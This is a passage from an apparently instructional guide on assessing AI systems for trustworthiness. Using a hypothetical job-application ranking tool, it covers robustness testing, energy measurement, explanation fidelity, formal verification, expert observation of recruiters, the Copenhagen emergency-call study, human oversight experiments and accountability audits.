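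The result of a robustness test depends heavily on which disturbances the assessor includes. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber et al., 2023) divides the possible inputs into three regions. Regular cases contain small disturbances, such as typing errors. Irregular cases contain large ones, such as a badly scanned CV. Error cases lie outside the system's intended use, such as an application in a language that the tool does not support. In error cases, the tool should raise an alert instead of producing a score. Forster and colleagues use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a system can work safely and effectively.

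Suppose the tool agrees with an expert panel on 96% of typed applications and 70% of scanned ones. Overall agreement is 94.7% if scans make up 5% of the test set, but 88.2% if they make up 30%. A provider that declares scans outside the tool's domain can report 96% without improving the tool. Excluding scans is legitimate only if the employer keeps them away from the tool and has a person read them. The assessor should also find out who sends scans, because excluding scans could disadvantage older applicants.

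A certified bound covers every disturbance within a stated limit, whereas testing covers only a sample. Suppose a simple version of the tool awards four points for each year of experience and half a point for each mark in an accounting test. If errors in reading a CV can change the experience by at most half a year and the mark by at most three, the score can change by at most 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3, or 3.5 points. With a cut-off of 65, an applicant who scores 71 will stay above it despite any such errors, while one who scores 67 has no such guarantee. The assessor can then report the share of applicants whose outcome these errors cannot change.

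For a neural network, software can pass the whole range of possible inputs through it layer by layer and calculate outer limits on the score. These limits are often much too wide, so a failure to certify an applicant does not mean the outcome would change. The method also works best for small numerical changes. "Ledger clerk" and "accounts assistant" may describe the same job, but the tool may represent them by very different numbers, and nobody has a complete list of harmless rewordings, so for text the assessor will mostly have to rely on sampling.

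### Energy use

Measuring a server's electricity consumption is easy because electricity has an agreed unit and cheap, accurate meters. The dispute is about which electricity to count. In figures Google published in August 2025 for its Gemini assistant, a typical text prompt used 0.10 watt-hours (Wh) when Google counted only the active AI chips, and 0.24 Wh when it also counted supporting processors, idle machines and data-centre overheads such as cooling. Neither figure included training the model.

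The difference can be much larger for a tool that few people use. Suppose the ranking tool has its own server, which draws 200 watts when idle and 700 watts when working. It takes ten minutes a day to rank 300 applications. Cooling and other overheads add 30%. Training used 2,000 kilowatt-hours, and the provider expects the model to rank 500,000 applications in its lifetime.

| What the assessor counts | Energy per application |
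|---|---|
| Only the extra power while the tool is ranking | 0.28 Wh |
| All the server's power while the tool is ranking | 0.39 Wh |
| The server's idle time as well | 16.3 Wh |
| Cooling and other overheads as well | 21.2 Wh |
| A share of training as well | 25.2 Wh |

The last figure is ninety times the first, and both are correct, but they suit different decisions. An employer already running the server needs the first to estimate the effect of one more application. To choose between this tool and a rival, an employer needs the last, calculated the same way for both products. The training share is the least reliable part because it depends on a sales forecast. If the model ranks only 50,000 applications before the provider replaces it, the share rises from 4 Wh to 40 Wh.

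Energy use has no natural pass mark, so the most defensible threshold is relative. If a smaller model ranks applicants equally well with a tenth of the electricity, the provider should have to justify using the larger one. The meter reading does not measure the resulting emissions or water use, which depend on the power supply and the cooling system. It also leaves out changes in behaviour. If cheap screening leads the employer to advertise more widely and attract twice as many applications, total consumption may rise even as consumption per application falls.

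### Explanations

Explanations are the hardest of these four attributes to verify with numbers, because a good one must both match how the model works and help a person. Many tools use feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the result. The ranking tool might report that an accounting qualification added twelve points and a career break subtracted eight.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to measure how faithfully a feature-importance explanation reflects the model. In a perturbation test, the assessor removes or changes the features the explanation ranks as important and checks whether the model's output changes accordingly. In a localisation test, the assessor uses artificial data in which the decisive feature is known and checks whether the explanation identifies it.

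Both tests can mislead. Removing a job from a CV to see how much it mattered leaves a gap, which the tool may treat as a career break. Artificial data avoids that problem, but the model may have reached the right answers by using a feature other than the intended one. Baer and colleagues note that the two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same explanation, and that different explanation methods can give conflicting accounts of the same decision. A provider could therefore choose the most flattering method. The assessor should require the provider to commit to one method in advance and report how often a second method gives a different main reason.

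Baer and colleagues also tested whether higher fidelity helps people. They showed 200 participants graphs of artificial data, with highlighting meant to show which part had determined a simulated AI's decision. The highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on another 20 without feedback.

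Participants predicted less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. Accuracy did not fall between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants scored well above chance. Some made accurate predictions but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' own ratings tracked their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so a satisfaction survey would not have exposed the bad ones. Recruiters might do better with job applications, which are more familiar than artificial graphs. Still, the study does not support a contract that treats 95% fidelity as meaningfully better than 90%.

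People may also understand an explanation without making better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better if they had always accepted its answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, though it affected how often people followed the AI.

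Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations reduced overreliance and improved decisions. Access to the source material may help more than an explanation of the AI's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people checked facts with an AI's help. They overwhelmingly named the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether or not they saw an explanation and whether or not the AI was right. For a recruiter, the equivalent would be a link from each of the AI's reasons to the relevant passage in the application.

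A defensible test would randomly assign recruiters to see the ranking with or without explanations, and compare how many planted errors each group corrects. The provider could claim that the explanations support oversight only if the group that saw them corrected more errors. Finding out whether recruiters use the explanations well on an ordinary working day requires observing them at work. Explanations for rejected applicants need a different test, such as whether applicants can use them to identify a factual mistake in their own case. An explanation may pass all of these tests even if the decision it accurately describes is unfair.

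### Rules that can be proved

Some ethical requirements are rules about what a system must never do, and an assessor may be able to prove that the system follows them. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reserve the term "formal methods" for techniques whose result a second, independent tool could check. In model checking, one such technique, an engineer writes a model of the system and a rule in a logical language, and software examines every state the model can reach. The software either confirms that the model follows the rule or produces a sequence of events that breaks it.

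Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster applied this technique to ethics in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their program, Ethan, chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, each plan is labelled with any collision it might cause and any rules of the air it would break. An ethical policy ranks the plans by the principles they violate. The model checker verified that Ethan chose a plan that violated a principle only if every other available plan was worse.

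A simplified case shows what a proof adds to testing. With four principles, a plan can violate any of 16 combinations of them, including none. With three plans, the aircraft can therefore face 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096, different choices. A model checker covers all of them, while a test pilot might try fifty.

The proof applies to the written policy and the modelled aircraft. If the planning software labels a busy road as empty, Ethan can follow its policy and still land on the road. The proof also takes the ranking of principles as given. Whether the policy puts too little weight on damage to homes is an ethical question that model checking cannot resolve.

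Later researchers have checked a wider range of rules. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao used a logic of obligations over time and automated theorem proving to examine COMPAS and systems that predict loan outcomes. Ghosh and Smith classified actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and used model checking on a drone in a changing environment. *Formal Raising* proposes applying such checks throughout an AI system's development.

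Validation includes checking whether the rules are the right ones. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choices in dilemmas with those of an ethicist. The machine passes if enough of its answers match. The test compares the rules with a standard outside them, but the result depends on which ethicist the assessor asks.

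For the ranking tool, the provider could prove that the software never sends a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. This would be useful because a test of a few hundred rejections could easily miss a rare fault, but a recruiter can still open an application and close it a second later. The provider could also prove that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the score. That proof is trivial if the tool does not use the field, and the tool could still deduct eight points for a career break.

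## Expert observation of people and systems at work

If a log shows that a recruiter closed an application four seconds after opening it, the assessor can't tell from the log whether she judged the application weak at a glance or trusted the ranking and never read it. The claim that recruiters can and do overrule the ranking depends partly on which of these they are doing. An audit interview would mostly reveal what recruiters are supposed to do, so the assessor needs qualified people to watch them work.

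Expert observation provides useful evidence when the assessor decides beforehand what the observers will look for and how they will rate it, so that a second team could repeat the exercise. Without this preparation, an expert's impressions from a morning in the office provide little evidence.

### Setting up the observation

For the ranking tool, the assessor might pair an experienced recruiter with a human factors specialist, who studies how people work with equipment. The recruiter can tell a sensible shortcut from a careless one. The specialist is more likely to notice things that recruiters have grown used to, such as a screen that requires an extra click to show anyone ranked below fiftieth. Neither should work for the provider or the employer.

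The scenarios should include an ordinary vacancy and some harder ones, such as three hundred applications on the afternoon of the deadline, a strong accountant ranked 180th because of a career break, or a manager who wants to know why a recruiter departed from the list. In a simulation, all twelve recruiters can face the same case, and mistakes don't harm real applicants. But a simulation has no real deadline or manager, so the observers should also watch some live sessions, although they usually won't know the right answer in those.

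For each session, the observers judge only whether the recruiter scrutinised the ranking. "Scrutinised" is vague, so the rating guide clarifies its meaning with examples.

| What the recruiter does | Rating |
|---|---|
| Opens several applications from outside the top fifty and can say why each stays or moves | Yes |
| Moves an applicant up after finding a qualification the tool missed | Yes |
| Opens applications from outside the top fifty but reads only the tool's summary | No |
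| Swaps two neighbours on the list without opening either application | No |
| Reads the top fifty closely and never looks further down | No, with a note |

An observer can learn a recruiter's reasons only by asking. Questions during the session may make her more careful, so it is better to ask afterwards, while replaying a screen recording with her.

The observers rate each session before they talk to each other. They then use the recording to review their disagreements. Either may change a rating, but the file keeps the original. If they still disagree, the report gives both ratings and both reasons. For example, the outside recruiter may consider a shortcut normal while the specialist thinks it lets errors through, and an inspector reading the file three years later should know they disagreed.

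### When two observers disagree

Suppose the two observers rate 50 sessions.

| | Second observer: yes | Second observer: no |
|---|---|---|
| First observer: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First observer: no | 5 | 15 |

The two observers agree on 35 of the 50 sessions, or 70%. The first says yes in 60% of sessions and the second in 50%, so by chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.65. The whole interval is below Pallikala and Hariprasad's target of 0.70.

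The assessor should not use these ratings to decide the claim. Recruiters scrutinised the ranking in 40% of sessions if both observers must agree that they did, and in 70% if one observer's judgement is enough. A third observer could break ties and produce a single figure, but this would hide the disagreement between the first two.

The assessor next goes through the fifteen disputed sessions to look for a cause. A split of ten to five could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence that the first observer is more lenient. More likely, the guide doesn't cover something that recruiters often do, such as opening an application, reading half of it and moving on. The assessor adds an anchor for that case, has both observers practise on other recordings, and gives them new sessions to rate, since rating the same 50 again would mainly test whether they remember the discussion. If kappa stays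 low, the observers probably disagree about what scrutiny is, and the assessor should report that disagreement as a finding.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every session gets the same rating. Suppose both observers say yes to 45 of 50 sessions and disagree on the other five, with one saying yes to three and the other saying yes to the remaining two. They agree 90% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The report should therefore list, next to kappa, the number of sessions for each of the four combinations of the observers' ratings.

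### Planting errors

Observers can plant errors to test whether recruiters catch mistakes, rather than judging only whether they look careful. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

Suppose the assessor places sixty strong applications near the bottom of various lists and the recruiters move every one up. If they normally missed 5% of such errors, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. When no errors are missed, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. If the recruiters miss three of the sixty, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper limit rises to about 12%.

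These limits apply only to errors like the planted ones. Recruiters who easily spot a chartered accountant in 290th place may still miss a good applicant whose experience has an unfamiliar job title. The employer also needs to spread the planted errors across the twelve recruiters, because if one conscientious person makes all sixty catches, the employer learns nothing about the other eleven.

The assessor should also count how many weak applications recruiters promote after the tool correctly ranked them low, because a recruiter who promoted every application would otherwise score perfectly.

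The share of errors that people catch also depends on how common the errors are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Recruiters may therefore catch a much larger share of errors on a test day packed with planted ones than in a normal month. Planting a few errors a week over several months is slower but more realistic.

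An assessor who tests on a live applicant list must also withdraw the invented applicants before they take an interview place, and restore the position of any real applicant whom the test moved down.

### Human factors evaluation

Makers of medical devices have done this kind of testing for years. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm. Manufacturers run early tests to find problems while designers can still fix them. In the final test, representative users carry out the critical tasks with the finished device under realistic conditions. Testers record errors and near misses, then ask the users what happened. The agency recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users.

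Testing with 15 people is enough to find common design faults. A fault that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects one user in fifty has only a 26% chance. If 15 recruiters had no problems, that would show that the override button is easy to find, but it would be weak evidence of how often recruiters miss a bad ranking.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) suggests judging people and machines as a team on observability (each can understand what the other is doing), predictability (each can to some degree anticipate the other) and directability (each can influence the other's behaviour). An observer could apply all three criteria to the ranking tool. To test predictability, for example, the observer could ask a recruiter to guess where the tool will place an application before she sees the result. The white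 paper also lists conditions to model when a person is the main backup, including fatigue, boredom, incapacitation and the loss of a communications link. Its requirements came from discussions in an expert working group, not from trials, so they are more useful as a source of scenarios than as a standard that systems must pass.

One of those scenarios, in the European Defence Agency's annex to the paper, follows a drone operator whose video link is likely to fail before the drone reaches an armoured vehicle. She can let the drone finish the attack by itself, but its software cannot distinguish friendly vehicles from hostile ones, and she cannot call off the attack once the link fails. She has control only through what she decides before then, which the annex calls "human-before-the-loop". An assessor who watched only the final approach would find no oversight to rate. Likewise, if an employer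 set the ranking tool to reject low-ranked applicants automatically, an assessor should watch the people who chose the cut-off.

The defence paper also argues that "human error" should be treated as an error of the whole system. An observer who sees a recruiter miss a planted error should therefore write down the time of day, the number of applications left and what was on the screen, because the employer can change those more easily than it can change the recruiter.

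### Z-Inspection and the Copenhagen emergency line

Z-Inspection, a process for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, has a mixed team work through scenarios to address ethical problems that an observer couldn't see at any single moment. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, applied it to a tool that has monitored calls to Copenhagen's emergency number since autumn 2020 and shows the dispatcher an alert when the words suggest a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of these cases, and each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%.

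The process has three phases, and the team keeps a log of events throughout. In the set-up phase, the team checks for conflicts of interest, recruits the experts it needs and decides what the assessment will cover. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) adds that the team should establish at this stage who asked for the assessment, whether it will leave out anyone important and what will happen to the results.

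In the assess phase, the team writes scenarios. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes the scenarios for a later case, a tool for predicting diabetes, as covering the system's aim, the people involved and their expectations, the process in which they use the system, and the technology. The experts then list problems in their own words before matching them to the principles and seven requirements of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. This order is sensible because people who start from a fixed list tend to find what is on it. Finally, the team checks claims against evidence. The resolve phase produces recommendations.

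About thirty people took part in the Copenhagen assessment. To stop one view from influencing everyone, they split into four groups, one each on ethics, law with healthcare, healthcare alone, and machine learning. The groups worked separately and merged their results in a workshop, identifying ten ethical issues and nine tensions between values. Nobody had settled whether dispatchers should obey an alert or merely consider it, or whether they had to justify ignoring one. The tool missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. It gave dispatchers no reasons for its alerts, and callers did not know it was analysing their calls. The team could not establish whether the tool was legally a medical device, and advised the tool's owners to ask the authorities.

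The most important evidence is a randomised trial by the tool's owners, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. When the model suspected an arrest, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of those with alerts and 90.5% of those without, a difference that chance could explain. In 22 cases they missed the arrest although the alert was on the screen. Earlier tests on recorded calls had found the model faster than dispatchers and better at detecting arrests, so an assessor who tested only the model would have expected a clear benefit.

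Zicari and colleagues offered several explanations for why dispatchers ignored alerts. Dispatchers may have distrusted a tool that gave no reasons, or grown tired of alerts, more than four-fifths of which were false. The alert may also not have looked urgent enough, because dispatchers had helped to design it. The team's workshops, interviews and trial data could not settle the question. A good way to find out would have been to replay recorded calls to dispatchers, with alerts, and ask them about each alert they ignored.

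Their account also shows why a second reader should check the consolidated list. They write in one place that dispatchers helped to design the alert in several workshops, and in another that dispatchers "were not involved in the system design". The second statement may refer only to the model, but anyone who wants to blame the alert's design needs to know whether it does.

The team kept the tool's vendor out of the analysis to avoid conflicts of interest and signed no confidentiality agreement, so it never saw the details of the model. By contrast, *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for interviews and a safety case for a similar tool in Wales. Its six authors included two employees of Corti, a Danish company that develops such software, which would have given the group better access but less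 independence.

Z-Inspection has the usual weaknesses of a voluntary scheme. Its experts are unpaid, which protects them from one kind of pressure but limits how much time they can give. Vetter and colleagues say that the first five assessments were all self-assessments done with the systems' owners, who are not required to follow the recommendations. The 2021 paper also does not cover the checking of claims, which the team left for later work. The paper is therefore good evidence that the process finds problems, but much weaker evidence that it can confirm their absence.

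### Asking experts to estimate

The employer may want to know about effects that can't be observed yet, such as whether recruiters will lose the ability to judge applications after two years with the tool. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects expert estimates of such effects without a meeting in which the most senior person dominates.

Suppose nine experts estimate how many of twenty planted errors recruiters will still catch in two years. In the first round, the answers range from 4 to 16, with a median of 11. A facilitator shares the answers and reasons anonymously. The expert who answered 4 wrote that recruiters at another company stopped reading applications within months. In the second round, the range narrows to 5 to 12 and the median falls to 8.

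The experts may have changed their estimates because they learned something or because they were tired of being outliers, so the report should give both rounds of estimates and the reasons of anyone who remained an outlier. The assessor can also test the experts, as the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed, by mixing in questions to which only the facilitator knows the answer and giving more weight to the experts who answer them well. Even then, the median of 8 is a forecast, so the employer should check it in two years' time by planting twenty errors and counting how many are caught.

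### Do overseers correct biased advice?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment on this question. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from human resources and half from banking. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

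One group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals with AI recommendations which kind of AI they had, and warned the generic AI group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

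The warning made little difference, as the professionals followed the two AIs equally often. They somewhat favoured women without AI, favoured neither gender with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An employer could present this much disagreement as proof of vigilant oversight, but the biased AI still changed who got the job.

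The experiment paid human resources professionals about €6 on average and banking professionals about €4.40. For most of them, following either AI was the best way to earn more, so resisting the biased one meant earning less. This limits what the experiment shows, but real recruiters have incentives too. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An assessor watching recruiters should therefore find out what the employer rewards. If it rewards the number of vacancies filled per week, recruiters who read carefully are at a disadvantage.

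The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support both points. They support the second mainly because people overseeing the fair AI still showed a preference by nationality.

Wilson and colleagues found a stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI advice. Without biased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

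### What the rules ask of overseers

The law often treats a human reviewer as a safeguard. *Better Together* cites two judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice linked human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, while front-line staff take the blame for errors.

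Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before they start using it. The critique is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present, and weaker where someone tests the overseers. The experiments do not show that oversight always fails, but they make it unreasonable to assume that it works. An employer that relies on its recruiters to correct the ranking tool should have to produce the results of a planted-error test, even though a private company has no public body to approve them.

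Draft rules for medicines factories come close to requiring this. Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, after about 1,300 comments. For critical uses, it would allow only models that do not change in operation and always give the same output for the same input.

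A manufacturer may test a model less if a human operator makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records. In some cases, the operator may have to check every output. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer needs to measure how well its people perform now.

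Few employers could meet that last condition in hiring. They would need to know how many good applicants their recruiters overlooked before they had the tool, and hardly any employers keep such figures. An assessor who starts work before the tool is introduced can still collect them by planting strong applications in unranked piles.

### Where observation fails

People work differently when someone is watching, and the tool's logs show roughly how much. If recruiters spend a median of 50 seconds on each application in the month before the observers come, 90 seconds while they are there and 55 seconds afterwards, the observers have seen what recruiters can do rather than what they usually do. Longer visits help because people get used to being observed. A written promise that managers will not see individual results also helps. The Copenhagen researchers did not compare individual dispatchers,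 partly because they did not want to risk losing the dispatchers' cooperation. That was understandable, but it meant they could not tell whether a few people accounted for most of the ignored alerts.

Experts can also share a blind spot, which a high kappa will not reveal. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. Each rating looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. A comparison by site over several months showed that no incident at one site had ever been rated high-risk. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so its reports lacked the words the model relied on. No observer sitting beside the quality staff would have noticed this. For the ranking tool, the assessor should therefore combine observation with totals for each group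 and type of job, and include at least one observer from outside recruitment.

The people a system affects are often left out. The designers in Copenhagen did not consult callers or patients, reasoning that the patients were clinically dead and that callers did not care what the dispatcher's screen looked like. But callers have an interest in whether the tool recognizes speech in their accent. The assessment team included patient representatives and recommended involving possible future callers.

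Rejected applicants are just as easy to leave out, since they are never in the room with the recruiters. The assessor can show some recorded sessions to the panel of past applicants, with identifying details removed. Suppose a recruiter reads a whole application, decides that a two-year gap shows a lack of commitment, and leaves the applicant in 180th place. Both observers would rate the session "yes" because the recruiter scrutinised the ranking. A panel member who had spent two years caring for a parent would probably ask why the guide has no question about the recruiter's reasons.

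## Auditing the process behind the system

The assessor judges accountability by examining whether the two companies have a sound procedure for dealing with errors and whether their staff follow it. Running the ranking tool cannot test accountability, because an error may take months to surface and it becomes clear only then whether anyone will answer for it.

Hospitals also judge whether surgical instruments are sterile by checking the process used to sterilise them. Testing a scalpel for bacteria would contaminate it, so the hospital checks the steriliser's temperature, pressure and running time. Those readings are good evidence because engineers have confirmed that the same cycle kills highly resistant spores, but few ethics procedures have comparable evidence that they work.

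A process audit provides stronger evidence when bad providers are less likely to pass it. Suppose half of all providers handle errors well, and that 90% of these good providers and 60% of the bad ones can produce signed review forms. Seeing the forms raises the probability that a provider is good from 50% to only 60%. If the auditor also traces randomly chosen complaints, and 90% of good providers but only 15% of bad ones would pass both checks, passing both raises the probability to 86%.

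Inferring that a system is ethical from the process behind it is weak if nobody knows whether the procedure works, if staff can fill in the records without doing the work, or if the procedure has never stopped anything. If an ethics board approved all sixty projects it reviewed, they may all have been good, but the auditor should ask for an example of a project that the board changed.

A company with a certified process can still sell a harmful product. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body (outside assessor), was approving its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice in *Schmitt* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited eight times in ten years, announced every visit, and never inspected the devices or the business records. The patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would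 have exposed the fraud. The court held that notified bodies have no general duty to make such checks, but must act if they have evidence that a device may not comply.

Defenders of process audits can fairly reply that a better audit would have caught this. But in saying so, they concede that a certificate is of little use unless the reader knows what the auditor looked at.

### Auditing the claim that a named person answers for errors

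In the example, the contract names the employer's head of recruitment as responsible for the ranking tool's errors. The assessor, now acting as auditor, limits the audit to version 3.2, the junior accounting vacancies and the past twelve months. It covers both companies because a complaint can stall at either one.

The auditor sets the criteria before opening any files:

- Every complaint about a ranking reaches the head of recruitment within five working days.
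- She decides the complaint and records her reasons.
- She can suspend the tool without anyone else's permission.
- A deputy has the same powers when she is away.

The auditor must not have designed the complaints procedure, and must not report to the head of recruitment. The employer agrees in writing to open its complaints log, email and access settings to the auditor, and the provider does the same for its support records. If either refuses, the auditor should note the refusal in the report.

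The log contains 80 complaints. The auditor draws 20 at random from the whole list, because the employer would probably pick its best cases if it chose the sample. If the employer mishandled eight of the 80, a sample of 20 has a 91% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 30 has a 98% chance. Sampling the log cannot reveal complaints that nobody logged, so the auditor also searches the recruiters' inboxes and submits a few test complaints.

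In the interviews, the auditor asks recruiters and the provider's support staff separately who is responsible for errors, before showing them the contract. Differing answers would themselves be a finding. The auditor also asks the head of recruitment to describe the last time she suspended the tool, which reveals more than asking whether she can. She says she suspended it in May.

The auditor then traces one complaint from the policy to the log. On 3 March, a rejected applicant wrote that the tool had overlooked her accounting diploma. The policy required her complaint to reach the head of recruitment by 10 March. Instead, a recruiter forwarded it to the provider, which replied on 20 March that the employer's settings were to blame. The ticketing system closed the case automatically when the reply arrived, and the head of recruitment first hears of the complaint from the auditor.

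An assessor who works backwards from a log entry can find things the policy does not mention. The tool's log shows a suspension on 9 May. The head of recruitment had requested it by email on 3 May, because only the provider's engineers have the access rights to suspend the tool. During those six days, the tool ranked the applicants for another vacancy. Under the assessor's original plan, this refutes the claim, since the person named cannot suspend the tool herself. She had not lied in the interview, because she thought sending the email counted as suspending the tool.

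Each finding should give the criterion, the evidence and the extent of the problem. The employer can fix or dispute a specific problem, such as "In 6 of 20 sampled complaints, the head of recruitment made no decision", but not a vague one, such as "Accountability needs strengthening". The sample also suggests that the head of recruitment made no decision in between about 12 and 40 of the 80 complaints.

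The employer reopens the six cases and looks for others like them. It also has to fix the causes by turning off automatic closure and getting the head of recruitment and her deputy the right to suspend the tool. Three months later, the auditor returns, samples 20 new complaints and asks the head of recruitment to demonstrate suspending the tool. Even if all 20 complaints are in order, up to about 14% of complaints could still be going wrong.

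### Who pays the auditor

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and the reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a random group of plants. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

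The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than accountability. Still, a second auditor could retrace five of the 20 complaints, and the contract could let the employer's works council choose the auditor.

Certifiers already follow some rules on independence. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It adds requirements, such as auditors' knowledge of AI, to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Those general rules bar certifiers from selling advice on the management systems they certify, and individuals who have advised a client must normally wait two years before auditing it. The client still pays the certifier, though. Certifiers can argue that losing their accreditation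 would cost them far more than losing one client, but this is a good argument only if someone checks their work often enough to catch a false pass.

### The ethics audit at AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), by Mökander and Floridi, is a case study of the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca, which had adopted its own principles for data and AI in 2020. They define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with moral principles. Over twelve months, they observed and analysed AstraZeneca's internal work as it prepared for and underwent an audit, which researchers have rarely been able to do.

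Earlier research had focused on metrics and ways of displaying results. At AstraZeneca, the main difficulties were ordinary problems of running a large company. Its parts worked quite independently, which made it hard to apply one standard to all of them. The company had to decide which systems the audit should cover, explain the changes to staff, and persuade them to take part. It also struggled to measure what the audit and the wider governance effort achieved.

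The employer would also have to decide whether an audit of "all AI used in hiring" includes a spreadsheet that adds up test marks. A narrow definition of AI lets managers avoid the audit by calling their system something else, while a broad one uses up the auditor's time on harmless spreadsheets.

The study is good evidence that a multinational can carry out such an audit and of the obstacles involved, but not that the audit made any AI system fairer. It also covers only one company, which volunteered and may not be typical. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, as the paper discloses. The findings do not read like advertising, but the question of who pays applies to research on audits as well as to the audits themselves.

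### Frameworks for internal audits

An outside auditor usually arrives after the provider has made its design choices. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launch, while the company can still change or cancel the product. In five stages, the auditors define the scope and review the intended use, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system, and reflect on whether the remaining risks are acceptable. They keep a design history file so that others can reconstruct the decisions.

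Internal auditors have access that outsiders lack but, as Raji and colleagues recognise, they often share the company's assumptions. Raji and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imaginary company, so they explain how to organise such an audit but don't show how often one would stop a launch.

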